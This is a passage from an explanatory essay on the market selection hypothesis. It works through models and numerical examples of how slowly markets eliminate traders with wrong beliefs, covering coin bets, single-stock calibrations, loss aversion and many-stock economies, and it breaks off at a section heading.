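# How slowly markets eliminate traders and strategies that make mistakes

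## How a market takes wealth from traders who are wrong

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that markets shift wealth to traders with accurate beliefs until those traders own nearly everything and set the prices. Traders are in effect betting against one another, so someone who misjudges the odds should lose, on average, to someone who judges them well. Economists rely on this argument when they model prices as if everyone forecast sensibly. In practice, how long the process takes probably matters more than whether it eventually happens, because a process that takes a thousand years gives no reason to trust prices this decade.

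Economists first made this argument about firms. Critics of standard economics had pointed out that managers lack the information and tools to maximize profits in the textbook way. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, answered that they do not need to. Firms that make money stay in business, whether they made it through calculation, imitation or luck, and "those who suffer losses disappear." In Milton Friedman's better-known version from 1953, a business that happens to act as a profit maximizer would prospers and gains the resources to expand, while one that does not keeps losing resources and lasts only as long as outsiders supply more.

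Alchian's condition for survival was weaker than Friedman's. A firm only has to beat its actual rivals, since "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." The same applies in financial markets, where the best available forecaster may still be a poor one.

Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that if some group consistently forecasts stock prices better than average, its members accumulate wealth, their forecasts gain weight in the market, and the price moves closer to the true value. Lawrence Blume and David Easley, two economists at Cornell, began working on the problem in 1981 and gave the hypothesis its name. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) write that people had long found the argument compelling, but nobody had investigated it formally until recently.

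### What the theorems establish

Blume and Easley (1992) assumed that traders all save at the same rate and do not choose it. Traders who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth then end up with all the wealth, but if nobody follows that rule, the richest traders need not be the best forecasters. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and found that, among equally patient traders, the accurate ones prosper and the rest are driven out of the market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this result to a broad class of economies. Markets must be complete, meaning that traders can buy or sell a claim on every event they might disagree about. Total output must stay within fixed bounds, and traders must discount the future at the same rate, since patience also builds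 wealth. If those conditions hold and someone in the market is accurate, every trader who stays inaccurate vanishes, meaning that their wealth share, the fraction of all traders' wealth they hold, tends to zero. Traders whose share does not tend to zero survive, and attitudes to risk do not affect who survives.

Without complete markets, a trader who is wrong can gain wealth relative to one who is right. In their survey, Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset that doubles the money of whoever buys it. An accurate trader expects it to double. An optimist expects it to triple, and therefore saves more. Because there is nothing else to trade, the accurate trader can't bet against the optimist's mistake. He starts with half of the pair's wealth and has less than 5% of it eight rounds later. Blume and Easley concede that the example is contrived, but the effect it isolates is real.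 Over-optimism can increase a trader's share of wealth by making him save more, even though his forecasts are wrong.

Economic growth can also let inaccurate traders survive, depending on their risk aversion, a number that measures how strongly a trader dislikes risk. It is 1 for a trader with logarithmic utility, who values each doubling of wealth equally, and higher for more cautious traders. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) studies traders who differ only in their beliefs, and finds that a growing economy still eliminates the inaccurate ones so long as risk aversion stays bounded. If risk aversion rises without limit as people get richer, an inaccurate trader can survive. In one example, the inaccurate trader ends up with half of all consumption, because whichever trader pulls ahead becomes too cautious to extend the lead. In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*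 (Yan, 2008), traders differ in more than their beliefs, and survival depends on accuracy, patience and risk aversion together.

### A coin that one trader misjudges

All of these results concern what happens as time goes to infinity. The easiest way to get a speed is to put numbers into the example that Blume and Easley use to explain the theorems.

Two traders bet repeatedly on a fair coin. One claim pays a dollar if the coin lands heads, and another pays a dollar if it lands tails. The accurate trader, whose probabilities match the true ones, knows the coin is fair. The inaccurate trader believes it lands heads 55% of the time. Both have logarithmic utility and equal patience, so each round they consume the same fraction of their wealth and invest the rest. Logarithmic utility also leads each trader to divide the invested money between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities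 the trader assigns, whatever the prices are. The accurate trader therefore splits the money evenly, and the inaccurate trader puts 55 cents of every dollar invested on heads.

Suppose they start equally rich. The price of each claim is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, so heads costs 52.5 cents and tails 47.5 cents. If the coin lands heads, a dollar invested by the inaccurate trader becomes 55/52.5, or about $1.05, and a dollar invested by the accurate trader becomes 50/52.5, or about 95 cents. Tails does the opposite. Both traders paid the same prices, so the price cancels when one trader's result is divided by the other's. Heads multiplies the ratio of the inaccurate trader's wealth to the accurate trader's by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, and tails multiplies it by 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. In general, each round multiplies the ratio of two traders' wealth by the ratio of the probabilities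 they gave to what happened.

One heads and one tails together give 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the inaccurate trader falls 1% further behind with each such pair of tosses.

Logarithms turn this into an average rate. If the true probability of heads is p and a trader believes q, then an accurate rival gains on that trader, per round and in the logarithm of wealth, an average of

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

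This quantity is the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, between the true and the believed probabilities. With more than two possible events, it has one term for each event. Relative entropy is zero when belief and truth match, positive when they differ, and infinite for a trader who rules out something that can happen. Two traders' growth gap is the difference between their average growth in the logarithm of wealth. It equals the difference between their relative entropies, so when one trader is accurate, it is simply the other's relative entropy. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) applies the same algebra to fixed investment rules of any origin. The algebra depends on how a trader splits the money, so the trader need not hold any belief.

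For the misjudged coin, the gap is 0.5 ln(0.50/0.55) + 0.5 ln(0.50/0.45), or 0.0050 per bet. Converting this gap into a time requires an end point, which the theorems don't provide because a share that tends to zero never reaches it. A workable measure is the elimination time, which is how long a typical wealth share takes to fall from 50% to 5%. Over that time, the ratio of the two traders' wealth goes from 1 to 1 to 19 to 1. The natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94, so the elimination time is 2.94 divided by the growth gap, or about 586 bets for this coin.

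How long 586 bets take depends on how often the trader makes a new, independent bet based on the same mistake. They take nearly six centuries at one bet a year, but a little over two years at one bet per trading day (about 252 a year).

| Belief about a fair coin | Growth gap per bet | Elimination time | At one bet per trading day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% heads | 0.0002 | 14,719 bets | 58 years |
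| 55% heads | 0.0050 | 586 bets | 2.3 years |
| 60% heads | 0.0204 | 144 bets | 7 months |
| 70% heads | 0.0872 | 34 bets | 7 weeks |

The gap grows roughly with the square of the error, so a trader who is off by one percentage point lasts about 25 times as long as one who is off by five.

The gap also stays at 0.0050 however wealth is divided between the two traders, but its source changes. When the inaccurate trader owns almost everything, heads costs about 55 cents, and the accurate trader's wealth grows through bets against that wrong price. When the accurate trader owns almost everything, prices are right, so the inaccurate trader gets fair odds and loses only by taking risk without reward. Gaining 10% and then losing 10%, for example, leaves a person 1% poorer.

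If a trader who believes the chance of heads is 60% takes the accurate trader's place, the trader who believes 55% is still wrong but is now the best forecaster in the market. The gap between the two is 0.0154, the elimination time for the 60% trader is 191 bets, and the price of heads settles near 55 cents. The same thing happens in Alchian's race, where the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf. In this model, selection cannot make prices more accurate than the beliefs of the most accurate trader.

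A trader with inaccurate beliefs can also survive by being more patient. Blume and Easley define a survival index, the logarithm of a trader's discount factor (the weight on next round's consumption relative to this round's) minus the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. Suppose a round is a year, the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.950, and the trader who believes in 55% heads has one of 0.955, half a percentage point higher. The extra patience raises the inaccurate trader's index by 0.0052, slightly more than the 0.0050 by which the error lowers it, so that trader takes over the market and the price ends up permanently wrong.

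A statistician weighing rival theories of the coin uses Bayes's rule, which multiplies the odds between any two theories by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to each toss. The ratio of two traders' wealth changes in exactly the same way. The price of heads is therefore the forecast of a Bayesian who took the traders' beliefs as candidate theories and their starting wealth shares as initial probabilities, and Blume and Easley conclude that "the market is a Bayesian learner." Wealth in this market can move only as fast as evidence accumulates, which explains much of the slowness. It typically takes around 586 tosses to establish, at odds of 19 to 1, that a coin is fair rather than weighted 55% toward heads.

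Traders who learn are even harder to eliminate. Blume and Easley compare Bayesian traders who all eventually find the truth but have different numbers of parameters to estimate. The trader with more parameters learns more slowly and vanishes. But when the difference is one parameter, the typical ratio of the faster learner's wealth to the slower learner's grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so going from 100 rounds to 10,000 multiplies it by ten. The elimination-time formula does not apply in this case because the gap in growth rates is not constant.

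### From coins to stocks

Stocks do not come up heads or tails. The usual model has an asset with a steady expected growth rate and random variation around it. Volatility measures that variation: it is the standard deviation of yearly growth. A volatility of 13% means that in about two years out of three, growth lands within 13 percentage points of its average. Now let a trader misjudge the expected growth rate by an amount d, when the volatility is s. Kogan and colleagues work with exactly this kind of error. After t years, the probability that the inaccurate trader had given to the observed history, divided by its true probability, is

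exp(−d²t/(2s²) + (d/s)Z),

where Z is a random term with a normal distribution, mean zero and variance t. As with the coin, this is also the factor by which the ratio of two logarithmic traders' wealth has changed. The random term averages out to nothing, and what remains is a growth gap of d²/(2s²) per year.

The formula follows from how an error changes a trader's portfolio. A trader with logarithmic utility tries to hold the growth-optimal (or Kelly) portfolio, which has the highest average growth in the logarithm of wealth. At given prices, an error of d changes the fraction of wealth that the trader puts into the asset by d/s². With an error of 1 percentage point and a volatility of 13%, that is 59% of the trader's wealth. Most people would consider this a serious mistake, but it lowers the trader's average growth by only 0.30 percentage points a year, because growth changes little near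 the best portfolio. The elimination time is therefore just under a thousand years. Models of one risky asset with parameters taken from real data mostly give elimination times of a century or more.

Higher risk aversion slows elimination further because traders make smaller bets on the same disagreement. When both traders share a risk aversion other than 1, the gap is d²/(2s²) divided by that number. With a constant risk aversion of 3, the gap falls to a third and the elimination time triples. In equilibrium, the ratio of the traders' marginal utilities has to mirror the ratio of their beliefs, and at a risk aversion of 3, the ratio of their consumption is only the cube root of the ratio of their marginal utilities.

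### How long luck can hide an error

The random term averages out eventually, but for a long time it is much larger than the drift. After t years, the logarithm of the wealth ratio has a mean of −d²t/(2s²) and a standard deviation of (d/s)√t. If the traders start with equal wealth, the chance that the inaccurate trader is ahead is therefore the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −(d/s)√t/2.

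With an error of 1 percentage point and a volatility of 13%, the trader who is wrong has about a 45% chance of being ahead after ten years. The chance is 40% after a forty-year career and 35% after a century. Ten years of results are therefore barely better than a coin toss at identifying which trader is wrong. If both traders have the same risk aversion, its level doesn't change these odds, because it scales the more accurate trader's expected lead and the random variation around it by the same proportion.

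Elimination time therefore describes the median case, in which the inaccurate trader is left with 5% of the pair's wealth. For logarithmic traders, the inaccurate one still has about an 11% chance of being ahead at that time, whatever the size of the error. In roughly one case in ten it holds more than 54% of the pair's wealth, and in another one in ten it holds less than 0.25%.

Alchian warned against treating long survival as evidence of skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. Alchian reports that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would be playing after a thousand years.

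J. Bradford De Long and three colleagues argued in 1991 that inaccurate traders who each have separate luck could thrive as a group even though almost every one of them eventually fails, because the few lucky ones grow so fast. Blume and Easley call this a misuse of the law of large numbers. They show that the group's share eventually goes to zero with any fixed number of traders, and holds up forever only if one first assumes infinitely many. This seems right about the distant future, but it is less conclusive over years or decades. In a large group with separate luck, total wealth can follow the average trader's wealth, which a few big winners pull up, for quite some time before it follows the typical trader's. De Long's argument doesn't apply to the believers in 55% heads, because they all bet on the same coin and share the same luck.

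### Wealth share, price impact and exit

"Elimination" can mean that a trader's share of wealth shrinks, that the trader stops affecting prices, or that the trader goes bankrupt or leaves the market. These can happen at very different speeds. The formulas above apply only to the wealth share.

Price impact is how much a trader or group changes market prices, whatever its wealth. In the coin market model, price impact and wealth move together because the price is an average weighted by wealth. When the inaccurate trader's share of wealth falls from 50% to 5%, the error in the price of heads falls from 2.5 cents to a quarter of a cent. Kogan and colleagues define price impact separately from wealth, by comparing prices with those in an economy where both traders hold the same beliefs. They find that it depends on how much a trader's share of consumption fluctuates rather than on how large that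 share is, so a trader can keep moving prices after his or her share of wealth has fallen almost to zero.

No one goes bankrupt in the coin market. The inaccurate trader always bets something on tails, so his wealth can keep shrinking but never reach zero. A trader is ruined only by taking a more extreme position, such as betting everything on heads, which loses everything the first time the coin lands tails. Firms can also go bankrupt without making mistakes. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms that maximize the expected value of the dividends they pay. Such a firm pays out so much that its reserves never rise above a ceiling, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Firms that keep more money in reserve have a chance of lasting forever, but their dividends have a lower expected value.

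Traders also leave the market without losing their money, when they quit, retire or die, and others replace them. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) presents a model in which new people keep arriving and the market selection hypothesis fails. Accurate traders would win if everyone lived forever, but they die before their accuracy makes them rich. At any moment, the price mostly reflects the opinions of wealthy people who were right some time ago.

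## One risky asset: estimates of a century or more

The easiest way to estimate how many years market selection takes is to model only the betting among investors. The simplest calibrated models do this, taking their parameter values from real data so that the results come out in years and percentages. In these models, an economy produces one stream of output that grows unevenly, and a single stock pays all of that output to its owners. Investors bet against one another on how fast output will grow, and none of them dies, quits or goes bankrupt.

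### The survival index

In Yan's version, which is the simplest, some investors know the average growth rate of output, while others hold a wrong belief about it that they never revise, whatever the evidence. Investors may also differ in patience and risk aversion. Yan combines these traits with the accuracy of beliefs in a survival index like Blume and Easley's, but with the sign reversed, so only the investor with the lowest index survives.

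Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, derives the index for a wider class of economies that includes Yan's as a special case. In that special case it comes down to

ρ + γg + d²/(2s²).

Here ρ is the investor's discount rate (the yearly rate at which the investor marks down the future), γ is risk aversion, g is the average yearly growth in the logarithm of output, d is the investor's error about growth, and s is the volatility of output.

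An investor who had the whole economy to herself would pay less today for an extra dollar of consumption the further in the future it came. Over long periods, the amount she would pay typically shrinks at a yearly rate equal to her index. When several investors share an economy, the one for whom this amount shrinks most slowly outbids the rest for consumption in the distant future and ends up with nearly all of it.

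Impatience and growth both shrink the offer. Growth does so because people who expect to be richer later have less use for an extra dollar then. How much less depends on their risk aversion, which in this model measures both how much they dislike risk and how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If output doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to an investor with a risk aversion of 1, and an eighth as much to one with a risk aversion of 3. So when investors differ only in risk aversion, the least risk-averse one takes over a growing economy, and the most risk-averse one takes over a shrinking economy.

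The error term arises, as before, because a mistaken investor assigns too low a probability to the history that occurs. She therefore bids too little for consumption in that history and too much for consumption in others.

If two investors have the same risk aversion, their growth gap is the difference between their indexes divided by that risk aversion. If they are also equally patient, this is the earlier formula for a misjudged stock. If their risk aversions differ, the winner eventually sets prices almost alone, and from then on the loser's share shrinks at a rate equal to the difference between the indexes divided by the loser's risk aversion. For a given index, a more risk-averse loser's share therefore shrinks more slowly.

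### How much the answer depends on volatility

Yan finds in calibrations that selection is "excessively slow." Its speed depends most on the volatility of output. The table shows results for an investor who misjudges growth by one percentage point a year and competes with an accurate investor who has the same preferences.

| Volatility of output | Cost of the error in the index, per year | Elimination time, risk aversion 1 | Elimination time, risk aversion 3 |
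| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 5.6 points | 53 years | 159 years |
| 3.8% | 3.5 points | 85 years | 255 years |
| 5% | 2.0 points | 147 years | 442 years |
| 8% | 0.78 points | 377 years | 1,131 years |
| 13% | 0.30 points | 995 years | 2,986 years |
| 16% | 0.20 points | 1,508 years | 4,523 years |

Elimination time rises with the square of volatility, so estimates range from half a century to well over a millennium depending on the volatility chosen. Choosing it is hard because these models treat output, consumption and dividends as the same thing, while in the data they differ. Total consumption had a volatility of about 3.8% over the twentieth century, while a common calibration for dividends uses 13%. Since people bet on stocks and have no easy way to bet on national consumption, the slower estimates, which use dividend volatility, look like the better guide.

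The short times at the top of the table are also doubtful because they depend on very large bets. Suppose two investors have logarithmic utility and equal wealth, but one is accurate and the other overestimates growth by one percentage point. At 13% volatility, their portfolios are ordinary: the optimist puts 130% of her wealth into the stock, borrowing the extra 30%, and the accurate investor puts in 70% of his. At 3% volatility, the optimist puts in about 6.6 times her wealth, and the accurate investor sells short 4.6 times his. They disagree by the same amount, but each bets far more on it because the stock is less risky. Lenders would be very unlikely to finance either position, and with smaller positions the optimist would last longer than 53 years.

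A one-point error is also a much worse mistake in a calm economy. An estimate of average growth from T years of data has a standard error of s/√T. Reducing that to one percentage point takes 169 years of data at 13% volatility but only nine years at 3%, so a careful person could easily be a point off in the more volatile economy.

Suppose the size of the error depends on the data. An investor estimates growth from T years of history, ends up one standard error away from the truth, and never revises the estimate. Then d equals s/√T, volatility cancels out of the formula, and with logarithmic utility the growth gap is 1/(2T). The elimination time is 5.9 times T, so an investor who learned from fifty years of data lasts about 294 years. This seems a fairer summary than any single row of the table, because the error is of a size that honest statistical estimation produces.

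### How little patience it takes to offset an error

At 13% volatility, the one-point error adds 0.30 percentage points a year to an investor's index. An investor who makes the error still has the lower index, and takes over the market, if their discount rate is more than 0.30 points below that of an investor who doesn't make it.

That is a tiny difference in behavior. An investor with logarithmic utility spends a fraction of her wealth each year equal to her discount rate. If the accurate investor spends $3,300 a year out of every $100,000 and the inaccurate one spends $3,000, the inaccurate one narrowly wins. A discount rate one percentage point lower offsets an error of up to 1.8 points.

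A small difference in risk aversion can also cancel the one-point error. In an economy that typically grows 2% a year, being less risk-averse by 0.15 (2.85 instead of 3, for instance) is enough. Muraviev adds habits, meaning that people judge their consumption against a standard of living based on the economy's past output. If risk aversion is above 1, a stronger habit helps an investor survive, because keeping up with a growing economy requires taking more risk. With a risk aversion of 3, an investor can make up for the error if their standard of living responds just 0.07 more strongly to past output than another investor's, on a scale where 1 means it moves in full proportion.

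So Yan is right that even slight differences in preferences can let an inaccurate investor dominate. This is a serious problem for the market selection hypothesis as a claim about the distant future, because nobody supposes that good forecasters are exactly as willing to save and take risks as everyone else.

It matters less over a human lifetime, since preferences that barely outweigh an error also shift wealth slowly. If the inaccurate investor has a patience advantage of half a percentage point, the accurate one still takes about 1,440 years to fall from 50% of the wealth to 5%. Without any patience advantage, an inaccurate investor who starts with half the wealth typically still has 43% after a century. In both cases, current wealth is the best predictor of wealth a hundred years from now.

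Larger differences in saving can outweigh better forecasts. If the inaccurate investor spends 2% of her wealth each year and the accurate one spends 4%, the accurate one's elimination time is only 173 years. Spending gaps of that size are surely common. Over a century, differences in saving probably shift more wealth between investors than differences in this kind of forecasting do.

### Investors who overreact to news

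An investor who is always a point too optimistic is slightly unrealistic, since real investors are more often accused of changing their minds too much. *Equilibrium Portfolio Strategies in the Presence of Sentiment Risk and Excess Volatility* (Dumas, Kurshev and Uppal, 2007) studies investors who swing between optimism and pessimism because they mistake noise for information.

In their economy, the growth rate of dividends drifts around a long-run average of 1.5% a year, and half of any departure from that average disappears in about three and a half years. Investors can't observe the growth rate. They see only dividends, which have a volatility of 13%, and a public signal that is pure noise. The accurate investors know the signal is worthless and estimate growth from dividends alone. The overconfident investors believe the signal has a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the growth rate.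 Both groups have a risk aversion of 3 and the same patience, and each starts with half of all consumption.

When the signal goes up, overconfident investors raise their growth forecasts and rearrange their portfolios, which moves prices. Since nothing real has happened, the forecasts later drift back and prices move again. With a risk aversion of 3, good news about growth lowers stock prices, because the resulting rise in interest rates outweighs the higher expected dividends. The overconfident investors otherwise plan sensibly, because Dumas and colleagues wanted to avoid the traders of some older models, who act at random and are easily exploited.

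The mistake is large. With these parameter values, an accurate investor's estimate of the current growth rate has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. Overconfident investors think theirs has a standard error of 1.5 points, but it is actually 6.4. They would forecast better if they ignored the data and assumed the long-run average every year, which would give an error of 4.7 points.

Even so, Dumas and colleagues calculate that the overconfident group's expected share of consumption is still about 20% after 100 years. They track consumption rather than wealth because a group's share of consumption measures its influence on prices in this kind of model.

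Muraviev's general index also covers this economy, which gives a check on the result. This degree of overconfidence worsens the group's index by 6.7 percentage points a year. With a risk aversion of 3, that implies a growth gap of 2.2 points a year and an elimination time of about 130 years. After a century, the overconfident group's typical share would be roughly 10%. The expected share is about twice as high because it averages in the lucky histories, in which noise pointed the right way and the group kept most of its consumption.

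The one-century estimate assumes extreme overconfidence, since investors who believe in a correlation of 0.95 are treating a worthless signal as nearly perfect. Milder overconfidence would survive much longer. If investors believe in a correlation of 0.5, which is still a bad mistake, the same calculation gives an elimination time of about 720 years.

The extra volatility of stock prices also fades slowly. In this model, it rises almost in proportion to the overconfident group's share of consumption. If that share falls from 50% to an expected 20% over a hundred years, about two-fifths of the extra volatility remains.

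Dumas and colleagues leave learning out of the model and suggest that overconfident investors' losses are too gradual for people to detect easily. As a rough estimate from the index, evidence against the overconfident view builds up at the full 6.7 points a year, because risk aversion slows the movement of wealth but does not affect the evidence. It would typically take about 44 years of data to establish, at odds of 19 to 1, that the signal is worthless. That is a long time, but it is a third of the elimination time, so investors willing to consider that they might be wrong would usually find out long before the market eliminated them.

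### Why accurate investors hold back

According to Dumas and colleagues, accurate investors are slow to take money from overconfident investors, who forecast so badly, because the overconfident group is itself a source of risk. An accurate investor who disagrees with the market today cannot count on the price moving toward their estimate tomorrow. The next burst of noise may push it further away, and the position would lose money in the meantime.

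This affects portfolios even when the two groups agree. Accurate investors know that the next signal will make the groups disagree, but not which group will be more optimistic. So they hold less stock than their share of total wealth would suggest, sell long-term bonds short, and keep the difference in short-term deposits, the only asset that cannot lose value when the other group changes its mind. They hold large amounts of stock only when they are much more optimistic about growth than the other group. They divide their wealth in almost the same way however overconfident the other group is, even if it overreacts only slightly.

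To profit, the accurate investor therefore has to spot a wrong price, predict how the overconfident group's opinions will move, and hedge in case that prediction fails. This caution accounts for the division by 3 in the growth gap. If both groups had logarithmic utility, the elimination time would be about 44 years instead of 130.

Selection also does not always favor the investor who is closest to rational in the everyday sense. In one of Muraviev's cases, the public signal is useful, with a true correlation of 0.5, yet an investor who thinks it is worthless outlasts one who believes the correlation is above about 0.89. The second investor's heavy bets on the signal cost more than the opportunities the first investor misses by ignoring it.

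### Investors who hate losses

A trader with correct beliefs can also be at a disadvantage. In *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, Easley and Yang model a market with two investors who both know the true odds. One is ordinary, and the other is loss-averse, which means the other feels a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

They treat each period as a year and let output grow by 6% or shrink by 2%, with equal probability, which matches the average growth and volatility of consumption over the twentieth century. The loss-averse investor cares about consumption, like everyone else, but also about how his stock does compared with a riskless bond. In their main case, a dollar of loss counts 2.25 times as much as a dollar of gain, a value from experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Another parameter sets how much these gains and losses matter to him relative to consumption.

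This is enough to keep him out of the stock market. When only ordinary investors with logarithmic utility set prices, the stock returns on average just 0.15 percentage points a year more than the bond. A dollar in the stock either beats the bond by about 4.2 cents or trails it by about 3.9 cents. To the loss-averse investor, the loss feels like 8.8 cents, so each dollar in the stock feels like an average loss of 2.3 cents. Buying less stock does not solve this, because the felt loss shrinks only in proportion to the holding. An ordinary investor's dislike of risk shrinks with the square of the holding, so she always finds a small amount of stock worth having.

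Easley and Yang find that if two investors differ only in loss aversion, the loss-averse investor's share of wealth eventually shrinks toward zero for realistic parameter values. After 100 years, however, he still has, on average, more than half of the share he started with.

The reason is that he gives up very little by staying out of a stock that pays so little extra. In the simplest case, his rival has logarithmic utility and both save the same fraction of their wealth. If they start equally rich, she has to own all the stock, which is worth twice her wealth, so she borrows from him to buy it. The extra return has to rise to about 0.3 points a year for her to do this, and her wealth grows about 0.3 points a year faster than his. As she gets richer, she requires less extra return to hold the stock, so that return falls and her advantage drops toward 0.07 points. His share of their wealth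 goes from 50% to about 44% in the first century and would take roughly 2,600 years to reach 5%. A more risk-averse rival would demand a higher return for holding the stock, so the loss-averse investor would fall behind sooner.

He has much less effect on prices when there is also an ordinary investor in the market. If everyone were loss-averse, somebody would still have to own the stock, and its extra return would have to rise to about 1.4 points when these feelings carry substantial weight. With an ordinary investor in the market, he leaves, and her preferences determine the extra return. Easley and Yang conclude that selection works slowly on wealth but well on prices. That seems mostly right, although his absence has some effect while he is still rich. Because she has to carry all the risk, the extra return in the example doubles from about 0.15 points to 0.3, which is still far below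 1.4.

So a group can stop affecting prices long before it loses its wealth, the reverse of the case Kogan and colleagues describe. A loss-averse investor who dislikes the price avoids the asset, while an optimist who thinks the price is wrong bets on that belief and so affects the price for as long as she has money to bet.

As in Yan's model, differences in saving can overturn the result. Easley and Yang find that a 2% difference in the patience parameter can be enough for the loss-averse investor to dominate in the long run. A higher elasticity of intertemporal substitution has the same effect. This elasticity measures how strongly people shift spending toward the future when saving pays more. If the ordinary investor's elasticity is 0.5, an elasticity of 0.7 lets the loss-averse investor dominate, because it raises his saving rate by almost two percentage points.

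Loss aversion also affects saving directly, by making the future look less rewarding. If the elasticity is above 1 for both investors, the loss-averse one saves less and declines faster. If it is below 1, he saves more to make up for his poor prospects. The extra saving helps him at first, but it fades as his rival grows richer and interest rates rise, and Easley and Yang find that it never outweighs the cost of his portfolio.

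The weak point in this estimate is the stock's extra return, which is far smaller in the model than the historical figure of about 6 points a year. With the historical return and a stock volatility of, say, 16%, an investor who never owns stock falls behind a fully invested one by 4.7 points a year, and the elimination time is only about 62 years. Easley and Yang report that their main results hold up in an extended model that reproduces the historical figure. Still, real people who avoid the stock market may lose ground faster than the loss-averse investor in the basic model.

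### One bet and no trading costs

All three models let investors borrow, sell short and trade as often as they like for free. Real trading costs would speed up some eliminations. If an overconfident investor loses an extra 1% of her wealth a year to fees, her elimination time from the fees alone is 294 years. The fees cost her more than three times as much as a one-point error about growth would at 13% volatility. Limits on borrowing and short selling would slow elimination, because investors who disagree would make smaller bets against each other and less wealth would change hands.

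Investors in these models are also wrong about only one thing at a time, and trading more often does not change that. The believer in 55% heads disappeared in a little over two years of betting every trading day, but each toss was a new test of the same mistake. With a stock, a one-point error about yearly growth shrinks to 1/252 of its size over one day, while the random variation shrinks only to about 1/16. The daily growth gap is therefore 1/252 of the yearly one, and a year of daily trading moves no more wealth, on average, than a single yearly bet. Faster selection requires an investor to make many separate mistakes at once, as in the multi-stock economy in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013).

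## Many stocks: decades instead of centuries

Investors in a real stock market can be wrong about hundreds of companies at once. Fedyk and Walden (2007), in *High-Speed Natural Selection in Financial Markets with Large State Spaces*, argue that this makes selection much faster than one-stock models suggest. They find that in many cases the time it takes is inversely proportional to the number of stocks, so a process that takes about 500 years with one stock takes about one year with 500. But when they calibrate their model to US stock data, selection takes about fifty years.

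The coin example shows why the number of stocks matters. At one toss a year, the believer in 55% heads had an elimination time of nearly six centuries. If 586 different coins are tossed every year and she makes the same mistake about each, her elimination time falls to one year, because an error of the same size is tested 586 times as often.

The analogy requires the coins to land independently and her to be wrong about every one of them. But stocks tend to rise and fall together, and people often make one big mistake about the whole market instead of hundreds of small ones about companies. How much faster selection gets depends on how independently the stocks move and how many separate mistakes she makes.

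### The growth gap with many stocks

Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility misjudges the expected returns of several stocks and never corrects herself. An accurate investor with the same preferences outgrows her by an average of

½ d′Σ⁻¹d

per year. Here d is the list of her errors, one for each stock, and Σ is the covariance matrix of returns, a table that records how volatile each stock is and how closely each pair moves together. With a single stock, the formula reduces to the earlier d²/(2s²).

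Her errors make her portfolio differ from the accurate investor's by Σ⁻¹d, and this difference is a bet on her mistakes. When prices are right, the bet earns nothing on average but adds risk, which lowers growth by half the variance it adds. In the earlier example, alternating between a 10% gain and a 10% loss lowers growth by half a percent per round, which is half the variance of 1%. The variance of her bet is d′Σ⁻¹d, so the growth gap is half of that. As in the coin market, the gap is the same when prices are wrong.

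Investors often judge a portfolio by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the riskless rate divided by its volatility. The square root of the same quantity, d′Σ⁻¹d, is the Sharpe ratio she wrongly expects from her bet. The higher the ratio she expects, the faster the market eliminates her. This takes about 24 years if she expects a ratio of 0.5 and about six years if she expects a ratio of 1.

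Fedyk and Walden also find that the speed is a known function of the inaccurate investors' sentiment (described by d in the formula above) and the real characteristics of the stock market (described by Σ).

### One shared error or many separate ones

Suppose N stocks all have volatility s and every pair has the same correlation r. The correlation is 0 if two stocks move independently and 1 if they move in lockstep.

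If the investor makes the same error on all N stocks, and the correlation between stocks is r, selection works N/(1 + (N−1)r) times as fast as it would with one stock. This equals N when the stocks are uncorrelated, but when r is positive it cannot exceed 1/r, however many stocks there are. If her errors are equally large but she is too optimistic about half of the stocks and too pessimistic about the other half, selection works N/(1−r) times as fast, which grows without limit as N increases.

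The table uses a volatility of 32% for each stock and a correlation of 0.25, which together give a large, equally weighted portfolio a volatility of about 16%. The investor misjudges each stock by one percentage point a year.

| Number of stocks | Elimination time, uncorrelated stocks | Correlation 0.25, same error on every stock | Correlation 0.25, errors that cancel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6,030 years | 6,030 years | (not possible) |
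| 10 | 603 years | 1,960 years | 452 years |
| 100 | 60 years | 1,553 years | 45 years |
| 500 | 12 years | 1,517 years | 9 years |

When she is equally optimistic about every stock, she wants to buy all of them, and they tend to fall together, so her 500 bets amount to one bet on the market as a whole. The modest speed-up in that column is also somewhat misleading, because it comes from comparing the market with a single volatile company, whereas the one-stock models already treat their stock as the entire market. A one-point error about a single asset with 16% volatility takes 1,508 years to eliminate an investor, and splitting that asset into 500 companies doesn't shorten that time if the error is the same for all of them.

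When her errors cancel, she buys the stocks she likes and sells short the ones she doesn't. The movements that all stocks share then drop out of her results, so the bet looks safer and she makes it larger. Correlation therefore speeds up the elimination of investors with such errors.

Most real errors mix the two kinds, which contribute separately to the growth gap. Suppose she is too optimistic about the 500 stocks by one point on average, but by 1.1 points for half of them and 0.9 for the rest. Those differences of a tenth of a point from her average error cut her elimination time from 1,517 years to 567. Small errors about individual companies can therefore widen the gap more than a much larger error about the whole market, provided she bets on them as heavily as the theory assumes.

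### Why fifty years and not one

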